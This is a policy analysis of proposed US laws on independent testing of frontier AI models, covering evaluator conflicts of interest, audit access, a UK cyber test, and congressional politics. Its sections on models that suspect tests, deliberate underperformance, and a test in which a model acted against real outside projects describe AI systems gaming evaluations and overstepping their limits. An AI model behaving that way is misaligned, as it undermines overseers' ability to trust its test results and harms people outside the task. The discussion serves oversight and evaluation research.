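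Congress could use compute to decide which models need a short screening test, and the results to decide which need a full evaluation. Suppose the five big developers release 30 models a year above 10^25 operations. If a full evaluation takes a team 15 working days, evaluating all 30 would take 450 team-days. If screening takes two days per model and sends six on for full evaluation, the total falls to 150. Screening would have to err toward full evaluation, because a model that wrongly passed would not be examined further. European law similarly treats a model above 10^25 operations as risky until its developer shows that it is less capable than the most advanced models, so developers there gain nothing by avoiding tests.

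Someone would still have to write the screening test. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI develop a capability-based definition with industry and update it regularly. Kaplan's proposal instead addresses how developers could slow down if their models improved faster than their ability to control them. He would combine tests of a finished model's capabilities with tests of whether it can evade monitoring and measures of how much AI contributes to building its successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a first set of the company's own figures on AI-led research. A regulator could use the same measures to decide which internal models to examine first, including models below 10^26.

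## How independent the testers would be and what their tests can show

The reliability of a screening test depends on who runs it. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would choose its own licensed evaluator, or IVO, and presumably pay it. Accountants and credit-rating firms have long worked for the companies they judge, sometimes with very bad results.

### Choosing and paying the evaluator

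Suppose an IVO earns $5 million a year from each of two developers and concludes that one of them has inadequate safeguards. If that developer hires a different IVO the next year, the first one loses half its income. Even if the developer makes no threat, the evaluators can work out what a harsh report might cost the IVO, and may give the developer the benefit of the doubt without noticing.

A ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't remove this pressure, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Evaluators may still expect future contracts or access to models to depend on favorable findings. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. AI evaluators would struggle to stay under those limits. The act's top tier would probably contain five companies, so an IVO paid equally by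 all five, with no other clients, would get 20% of its fees from each.

Some of the best evidence on this conflict comes from Gujarat, an Indian state where polluting factories have to hire private auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Some plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors more for accuracy.

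Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, while the technicians' measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

The economists changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. A second case comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. The rating agency Standard & Poor's began charging bond issuers in 1974, some years after its competitor Moody's did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Standard & Poor's ratings then rose to the level of Moody's.

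The Gujarat system is easier to run than one for AI because a smokestack reading has a right answer. Two honest IVOs could disagree about whether a safety framework is adequate, though a second team could at least check a test score. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an evaluator's findings. If the Under Secretary did this for randomly chosen reports as well as suspicious ones, every IVO would know its reports might be checked.

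### How far the remedies go

The July bill bans financial interests and result-based fees for the yearly auditor, but its section on IVOs contains neither ban. That section leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations, so a developer could promise its IVO a bonus for a good report unless those regulations forbade it. The sponsors could fix this by copying two sentences from the auditor section into the IVO section.

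IVOs would have to report their sources of funding and check their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. If an evaluator got 60% of its income from one developer, disclosure would reveal that but wouldn't make the evaluator less dependent. Disclosure would help most if customers and journalists could see the figures, but the July text doesn't say whether they could.

The threat of losing a license is stronger, though an official might hesitate to carry it out. If only three IVOs existed, revoking one license could leave a developer with nobody to assess it.

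Having the government assign evaluators, an option Trahan's office included in its November summary, comes closest to the Gujarat reform and would stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator. But the evaluators would then depend on the goodwill of the Commerce Department, which has political interests. Random assignment among qualified IVOs would reduce both problems. The full text would also need a rule for who sets the fee, since a developer that negotiates it could still keep the evaluator's budget too small for thorough work.

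Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, business customers, and a fund that a regulator or industry body would finance through a levy. They don't recommend one, because so few researchers have compared them, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. A levy would be small by the industry's standards. If each assessment cost $5 million a year, five would cost $25 million. The act's top tier starts at an average of $3.3 billion a year in AI development spending, so five companies at that threshold could cover the total by each paying about 0.15% of their spending.

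The Government Accountability Office would report on the IVO market every year and make recommendations to Congress, but its first report would come too early to be very informative. If a president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, the first report would be due a year later, when developers might not yet have to employ an IVO. The office could examine real contracts in its second report.

Individual evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. Many of the people who best understand frontier models used to work for the developers and still hold shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from owning shares in the company under audit, but would let a recent employee do narrow technical work as a subcontractor. That seems a reasonable compromise for such a small field, as long as the lead auditor really directs the work. The July bill would require a senior person at the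 IVO to sign each report, and research on financial audits suggests that signatures improve quality.

### Who could do the work in 2026

Trahan's office defended private evaluators in June, in Lori Trahan's office's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the earlier draft, as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". That may be true, but there aren't many of them. At the end of 2025, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety testing of frontier models. The main organizations specialize:

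- METR, a nonprofit with roughly 21 to 50 staff, tests what models can do and reviews some developers' own risk reports.
- Apollo Research, with about 15 to 20, looks mainly for deceptive behavior.
- SecureBio tests for biological risks.
- Irregular tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.
- Transluce studies what happens inside a model as well as what it writes.
- FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break through models' safeguards.

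The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which makes it larger than any of the private groups with published figures. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is much smaller. Accounting firms and companies that test corporate networks could do parts of an audit, but few of their staff know how to test a frontier model.

The specialists mostly test models, but an IVO would also have to judge a company's governance, monitoring and safety framework. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. An IVO would probably have to combine two kinds of firm, which the July text allows through subcontracting.

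The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is trying to build this market. Fortune (2026) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, announced it in January 2026. Brundage describes AVERI as a nonprofit think tank in *The Launch of AVERI*, and *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* says it works on standards for audits but doesn't perform them. It therefore wouldn't add to the number of IVOs. In July, AVERI called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal so far, in a statement included in *What They're Saying* from Lori Trahan's office, but it wanted the sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions.

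AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Brundage says those donors want more accountability, which is plausible. Their donations still show how hard it is to find money or expertise with no connection to the industry, and the bill would require every IVO to prove its independence from it.

### What evaluators see, and what they need

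In late 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, who could send a model questions and read its answers. A few got a model before its release, though rarely more than a few weeks early, and hardly any saw its training data or internal workings. Brundage and colleagues describe problems even with simple testing, such as developers limiting the number of questions, updating a model halfway through a test, or substituting a weaker version at busy times without telling the testers.

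Some evaluators have had better access. METR read one of Anthropic's risk documents unredacted, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. The table of contents in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that Anthropic's November 2026 technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 included a METR report on the model's capabilities.

All of this depends on the developer's consent, and in the 2025 survey Meta and xAI were less consistent than OpenAI and Anthropic about working with outsiders. A legal right of access would therefore have the most effect at the companies that have volunteered the least access. Under the July text, giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation wouldn't count as deploying it, so a developer could give early access without having to publish its release report.

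Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much an audit can establish. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What an audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Gaps between the documents and actual practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
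| 2 | Months; a partial view inside the model, internal records and staff interviews | Systems the company doesn't disclose; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years; full access to models, records and relevant staff | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

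The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as an early goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, the best existing work had reached only level 1, and the paper said level 3 might be possible by early 2027 if investment began soon.

An IVO's duties under the July bill look most like level 3, because it would monitor the developer continuously and examine internal use as well as public releases. But level 3 also requires funding from someone other than the audited company, so an IVO paid by the developer would not meet that standard, however much access it had.

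Access to the right model matters as much as depth of access. A developer may have a public model with strong safeguards, an experimental one that only its engineers use, and a version with fewer restrictions for one large customer. An evaluator who tested only the public model could write an accurate report and still miss the main danger. Even a careful test of the right model goes out of date if the company later connects the model to new tools or relaxes a filter.

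### The December cyber tests

With good access, evaluators can learn a lot about what a model can do. On 1 December 2026, AISI published tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's earlier simulated networks had no active defenders, and experts had built in a chain of weaknesses for the model to find. For Zero Energy, the institute planned against likely threats, reviewed the security design and deliberately left no way in. It wanted to see whether a model could find a route by itself, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

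GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the 12th, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The model's median cost per run was $168, the institute reported in "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy..." (December 2026).

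Twelve runs are enough to show that the result wasn't luck, but too few to measure the success rate precisely. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting 12 out of 12, so the true rate under these conditions is probably at least 78%.

The conditions limit what the result says about a real attack:

- **OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off.** The test shows what the model can do if someone gets around the safeguards or steals the weights. It doesn't show how often the public version would refuse.
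- **Nobody was defending the network.** Security staff at a real company might notice an intruder within five hours and shut it out.
- **A setup error gave the models extra starting access.** This made the task easier than the institute intended, by an amount that outsiders can't judge without a repeat of the test.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a reason to take the second condition seriously. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at simulated network attacks but only 52% at evasion (presumably avoiding detection), barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI's result seems to conflict with that, but the two organizations used different targets, and the setup error may explain part of the difference. A developer with a single IVO would get only one of these results.

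The experiment still showed a large difference between two generations of models, and the institute said it supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of the Astra models' cyber capabilities. The institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency responded by telling organizations to reassess their defenses now.

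Two models can now beat Zero Energy reliably, so it can't show whether the next model is better. At the median price, 12 runs cost about $2,000 in computing. Paying experts to build a harder network every few months costs more, and a testing law would have to fund that work as well as the tests.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluators find it harder to establish how a model will behave than what it can do. In an alignment evaluation, testers put a model in a situation where it could deceive someone or exceed its instructions, and record what it does. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in the institute's tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in such an evaluation.

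A behavioral test predicts how a model will act in ordinary use only if the model acts much the same way in both. Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios and see no misconduct. If the scenarios are a fair sample of ordinary use, the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate of misconduct is below about 0.3%. But if the model suspects a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 show how it acts when it suspects nothing. From those 40, the testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 7%.

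A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing its behavior. Anthropic looked for such changes in its own audits of Mythos 5.2, using tools that examine the model's internal workings. It found evidence linking awareness of the test to a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little about how the behavior changed, or by how much. The objection is fair, because an evaluator would need both facts to correct the results.

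The effect doesn't always make a model look safer. A model that thinks the people in a scenario are simulated may treat them worse than it would treat real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise against dismissing such misconduct as play-acting. They found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Misconduct in a test is therefore important evidence of a problem, while good conduct is weaker evidence of safety.

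A model's awareness that it is being tested is less of a problem for tests of ability. GPT-6.2 Astra needed skill to break into the network, even if it suspected the network was fake. A low score is less reliable, because a model might deliberately do badly to avoid restrictions. Evaluators with access to a model's internal workings are more likely to detect that, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues require some of this access at level 2.

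### When a test harms outsiders

Järviniemi and colleagues were investigating an accident at their own institute. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the internet and without its cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it acted against a real software project. Nobody suffered real-world harm, but AISI (2026) called the incident serious and has since improved its containment and monitoring.

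Internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. Testers allowed it because a model may do worse without it than in real use, so a test without it is safer but may underestimate the danger. The institute now studies the same kind of misconduct in simulations, and AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted it more often than earlier OpenAI models.

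If a well-funded government institute could make this mistake, a new private evaluator could too. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lists many subjects for the licensing rules but doesn't mention the security of test environments. The Under Secretary could add it and should do so before issuing the first license.

The bill's immunity for IVOs makes the gap more serious, because a court might apply the immunity even if the IVO's own test caused the catastrophe. An IVO could be sued for an accident that did $10 million of damage but might be immune if the damage reached $10 billion. The sponsors could exclude accidents during testing from the immunity.

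### Which aims of the bills tests could serve

Warner's bill would make the best use of tests like Zero Energy because it covers models based on what they can do and lets infrastructure companies look for weaknesses before a release. A run that takes a few hours would fit easily into the bill's 21 days if a suitable test already existed. A strong result would be enough to warn a power company, even if nobody knew how likely an attack was.

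Under the SAFE AI Act draft, tests could support a rule such as "no release if the model can break into a hardened network without help". A successful break-in during testing would show that the model has this ability, but a failed attempt would be less conclusive because another team might get the same model to succeed. Officials would therefore usually have better evidence for blocking a release than for approving one.

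An IVO under the FRONTIER Act could run the same attack with safeguards on and off to measure how much protection they give. It could catch a developer that overstated how well its filters work. But it couldn't get the probability of a catastrophe from those results, and it would need that probability for the act's comparison of benefits and risks.

S. 2938 would require measuring how likely a model is to deceive its operators or escape their control, which is the hardest thing to measure. Tests can show that a model sometimes does these things, but they can't yet rule them out, particularly when the model detects signs of testing almost every time it is tested. The Energy Department would also need records of what models do in ordinary use, including inside the companies that develop them, but the bill's evaluation program doesn't require incident reports.

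## The route through Congress and past the president

Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse. Its sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but it gets a new number and goes back to committee. The unanimous committee vote that H.R. 9363, the bill on CAISI, won in June will no longer count. The delay may be only a few weeks, since a committee that has already studied a text can approve it again quickly. Republicans control both chambers until January, and Cruz had said that the Senate draft he was negotiating could get a committee vote in this lame-duck session. But no text had been published by early December, which leaves little time.

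### How many Republicans each step would take

By 4 December Democrats had won 260 House seats and Republicans 173. No party has won a majority that large since 1990 (Lee 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). Two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on 12 December (Skinner 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). In the Senate, the Democratic caucus will have 56 of the 100 seats (Altimari and Lesniewski 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*).

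If every member votes and no Democrat defects, the numbers are:

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats have | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | None |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Winning both Louisiana seats would reduce the 30 to 28.

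House Democrats can lose 42 of their own votes and still pass a bill without Republican help. Michele Swers, who teaches American government at Georgetown University, told Lee that small groups can "wield a lot of influence" when a majority is narrow. In this House, however, it would take at least 43 Democrats to defeat a testing bill that no Republicans supported.

Senate Democrats have no such margin. Each Democrat who votes against ending debate raises the number of Republicans needed by one, and some of the new senators are moderates from Republican-leaning states such as Kansas and Texas, MPR News reported. If three of them voted no, the party would need seven Republicans.

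Republican senators Hawley, Young, Thune and Cruz have already worked on AI testing, and their terms all run past January. Hawley wants a compulsory federal program, while Young's bills rely on voluntary standards. Thune and Cruz were negotiating a draft that would also have overridden some state laws. A bill that satisfied all four would probably be weaker than most Democrats want.

Democrats could instead vote by simple majority to abolish the 60-vote rule for legislation, as the two parties have already done for nominations. This would help less than it seems, because they would still need 11 Republican senators to override a veto if Trump opposed a bill, and could easily find the four needed to reach 60 votes if he supported it.

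After receiving a bill, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If he does neither while Congress is in session, the bill becomes law without his signature, so Trump could let a testing law take effect without endorsing it.

Overriding a veto would require votes from about one in six House Republicans and a quarter of Senate Republicans. The FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors in July. The election may also have made it harder to find the other 27 House Republicans needed, because those who lost presumably came mostly from competitive districts, and those who remain have less to fear from voters who want regulation.

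Reluctant Republicans could help by missing the vote, since an override takes two-thirds of the members who vote. If 20 House Republicans were absent, 277 votes would be enough, and Democrats would need only 17 Republican votes. Absences wouldn't help end debate in the Senate, which takes 60 votes however many senators are absent.

### Who will run Congress and its committees

Schumer beat Van Hollen by 38 votes to 12 in the leadership election on 1 December, according to Senate sources cited in *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (Lee, 2026). The result is a poor measure of support for compulsory testing, even though Van Hollen had campaigned on it. Senators Peter Welch of Vermont and Ed Markey of Massachusetts, for example, said they voted for him because they saw a need for change and for a choice of leader. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries of New York will become speaker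 and largely decide which bills reach the floor.

Four committees matter most:

- **Senate Commerce**, which Cantwell is in line to chair, was responsible for S. 2938 and would probably handle any bill based on her framework.
- **House Energy and Commerce** had H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, and never voted on it. Its next chair will be a Democrat.
- **House Science** approved the CAISI bill. Lofgren wants to chair it.
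- **Senate Intelligence**, where Warner is the senior Democrat, oversees the NSA and so has an interest in his plan to have that agency host the tests.

Some senators want a separate committee for AI. In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy, as Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Hickenlooper repeated the idea in his November letter, released by his office. He wanted a committee with "the power and resources" to help the Senate keep up with the technology, and said it could complement the existing ones.

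A select committee is usually a temporary panel for a single subject. It can hold hearings and investigate, but it can send bills to the floor only if the resolution that creates it grants that power. Hickenlooper didn't say whether his would have it. If it did, the Commerce Committee would lose control of one of its most important subjects just as Cantwell was about to take over. Otherwise, the Senate would hold a second set of hearings while the Commerce Committee went on writing the law.

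Van Hollen instead proposed a bipartisan joint committee of the House and Senate. He also wanted to strengthen existing committees' oversight, according to Giella. A joint committee could spare companies from giving the same testimony twice, but Congress's current joint committees don't send bills to the floor either. Because Van Hollen was defeated, his plan has no sponsor in the top leadership job.

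Either kind of committee would need a resolution, members, staff and, for some of the work, security clearances. Democrats who want a law early in 2027 would do better to start with existing committees. A new committee makes more sense later, when somebody has to check whether the testing works.

### What the president has said and done

Trump has dismissed mandatory rules on AI and called existing law adequate. On 6 November, three days after the election, he said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI, according to Claims Journal.

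His administration has been less hands-off, as shown by its June order against Anthropic and the SI Force's December deadline for hiring outside auditors. Perhaps Trump accepts government pressure on developers but doesn't want a law that would limit his own discretion. The FRONTIER Act would limit it by requiring officials to follow a set procedure before restricting a model.

If this is right, a deal would have to give the president something he values more than that freedom. The obvious candidate is a single national rule in place of state laws, which he demanded in 2025 and which many Democrats and their allies oppose. Some Republicans have also become more open to a deal. In September Thune, who remains majority leader until January, was willing to negotiate over federal power to block unsafe models, which he probably would not have done if he had been certain of a veto.

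### Attaching a testing rule to a bill that must pass

Ed Mills of Raymond James told Rozen that Democrats could try to put AI rules into one of the bills Congress has to pass every year. A president can't veto part of a bill, so Trump would have to accept the testing rule or veto the whole bill.

The annual defense policy bill is the best-known vehicle. Congress has passed one every year for more than 60 years, and it covers military pay and programs that members of both parties want. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects online platforms from lawsuits. Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Few of those members would have defied him over internet law alone, so the override shows how much a bill's popularity can help Congress overcome a president's objections.

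This route suits some plans better than others. Warner's test-bed at the NSA is already a national security measure, and Congress often passes its yearly intelligence bill as part of the defense bill. S. 2938 would use the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories that the defense bill also covers. The FRONTIER Act's 74 pages on developers, auditors and licenses would be harder to fit in, and the committees that normally handle commerce might object.

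The defense bill still needs 60 votes to pass the Senate. Republicans could refuse to support it until Democrats removed the testing rule, and Democrats would then have to decide how long to delay a military pay rise. The bill also usually passes in December, so a rule attached to the next one might not become law until the end of 2027.

Annual spending bills are another option, but they are better suited to providing money than to setting permanent rules. Democrats could use one to give CAISI $100 million, the sum the June discussion draft proposed, which would let the government do more voluntary tests. They could also use reconciliation, the budget procedure that avoids the 60-vote requirement. But Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, which would probably rule out a testing mandate, and Trump could veto a reconciliation bill too.

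### Where the developers stand

Two of the largest developers proposed compulsory government testing in June 2026, though they disagreed about what should follow a bad result.

On 2 June OpenAI published its blueprint, which Khan reproduces with a commentary. The company argues that the world "needs more than voluntary commitments, individual company policies, and isolated regulatory interventions". Its plan would require developers to submit their models to CAISI before release. Large developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following the safety rules. In return, federal law would displace state laws on the same risks.

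CAISI could not block a release under this plan. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the rule's effect would depend on CAISI's staffing. If three companies submitted models in the same month and CAISI had enough people to examine only two, the third company could legally release its model untested. Warner's bill also gives the government a period of access but no veto.

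Anthropic went further on 10 June when, according to Khan, it proposed a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block models that fail its tests or reverse their deployment. The SAFE AI Act draft is the congressional plan closest to Anthropic's proposal.

Companies have commercial reasons to want such a law. A developer that delays a release for voluntary testing can lose customers to one that doesn't, whereas a compulsory test would delay both. The largest companies can also afford testing more easily. Khan compares OpenAI's audit and evaluation requirements to a "tollbooth" that a start-up would reach just as it tried to enter the top tier. The companies' support still seems useful to Democrats, because opponents will find it harder to argue that no American developer could tolerate a government test.

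It may not last through the drafting of a bill. OpenAI's blueprint doesn't define "severe risk", the term that determines what developers would have to evaluate, and it would have CAISI develop some of the missing test methods with the companies. Khan would rather the government build its own capacity, and suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private market. OpenAI might well support testing in principle but oppose a bill that let testers block a model's release.

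The industry has also tried to influence Congress through elections. Pro-AI political groups and Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns the developer of Grok, got almost nothing for their money in November, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), a summary of a column by the technology writer Casey Newton. Musk alone spent nearly half a billion dollars. Republicans considering voting for a testing bill may now worry less about such opposition.

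### Forecasts of a law

According to Rozen's article, any AI legislation faces "steep odds" while Trump is president, but Mills thinks a law is more likely than people expect. Both predictions could be right, because Mills gave no figure and was counting on a crisis to change the politics.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance of a serious AI disaster in the next two years, and that a law has a 50% chance of passing if one happens and a 5% chance otherwise. The overall chance of a law is then 18.5%. That is still unlikely, but nearly four times as likely as Trump's current position alone would suggest. Most of the disagreement is about the first two numbers.

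Shakeel Hashim made a much bolder forecast in the AI publication Transformer, predicting that a bill regulating frontier models would pass in the first months of 2027 and that Trump might even sign it, according to Newsroom America. Enacting a bill that soon would require either a quick agreement with the president or an override of his veto. Bipartisan Senate talks stalled in September, which suggests that a deal may take longer.

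Hashim could also be right even if Democrats don't get the testing they want. A short law could regulate frontier models by requiring safety frameworks and incident reports, or support testing by giving CAISI permanent status, without requiring an outsider to examine any model. Any forecast of whether "AI legislation" will pass therefore needs to define the term.

Newton is more cautious. He points out that the Democratic majority is too small to overcome a filibuster or a veto, and advises the party to have a second plan. He also thinks the party lacks a coherent goal, since people don't agree on what "safe" AI means. The long debate over social media had the same problem, and Congress produced little regulation and left most of the work to judges and juries.

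Democrats have some help from public opinion. Most voters in the October Reuters poll wanted new rules for AI, and voters in at least 38 jurisdictions approved bans or restrictions on data centers in November, according to Newsroom America. But Democrats could satisfy many of the voters who oppose data centers with a bill on electricity prices, which would take up some of the Senate floor time that a testing bill would need.

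Technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development and partly because they doubted that AI spending would pay off. The size of the drop therefore doesn't show how likely investors thought legislation was.

### What Democrats can do without a new law

From January, Democratic chairs will be able to hold hearings on any AI subject within their committees' responsibilities and subpoena evidence. Trump can't veto hearings or subpoenas. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) predicts that investigations in both chambers will hamper his last two years in office, and Markey has joked about how many subpoenas Democrats will issue.

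They could begin with the questions about security and unintended AI actions that senior House Democrats sent to five developers in October. If a committee got no useful answers in January, it could subpoena incident reports, safety test results and the messages in which managers decided to release a model. It could also question the staff who ran the tests. Witnesses who knowingly lied would risk prosecution.

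This could serve as a rough audit. If a developer had promised to test a model for biological risks before releasing it, investigators could compare the test and release dates. They could also check whether the developer had told its outside evaluators about the versions it used internally.

However, a subpoena can only produce evidence that already exists. If nobody tested a model, there are no results to hand over, and a committee can't order a developer to run an experiment or postpone a release. The committee could ask the developer to let CAISI examine the model, and publicly criticize the developer if it refused. That pressure might work on a company that sells to hospitals and banks, but it might not work on one that cares less about its reputation.

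Enforcement is also slow. If a company defied a subpoena, the chamber could vote to hold it in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, but Trump's appointees would decide whether to prosecute. A civil lawsuit could take months or years. Most large companies would probably negotiate over the scope of a subpoena rather than defy it.

Investigators will have more trouble getting information from the administration. Its framework for testing frontier models is still largely secret, and Democrats will want to know which models the government examined, what it found and whether any developer got special treatment. Officials may claim that the documents are classified or that executive privilege protects them. The Senate could then apply pressure in other ways, such as delaying the confirmation of Commerce Department nominees or attaching conditions to the department's budget, although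 a budget bill would again need Trump's signature.

Committee chairs can also ask the Government Accountability Office to review CAISI's work. The review could cover how many models CAISI had tested, how long each test took and how often developers had turned it away. Congress would then have much better figures for deciding how many evaluators a compulsory program needs.
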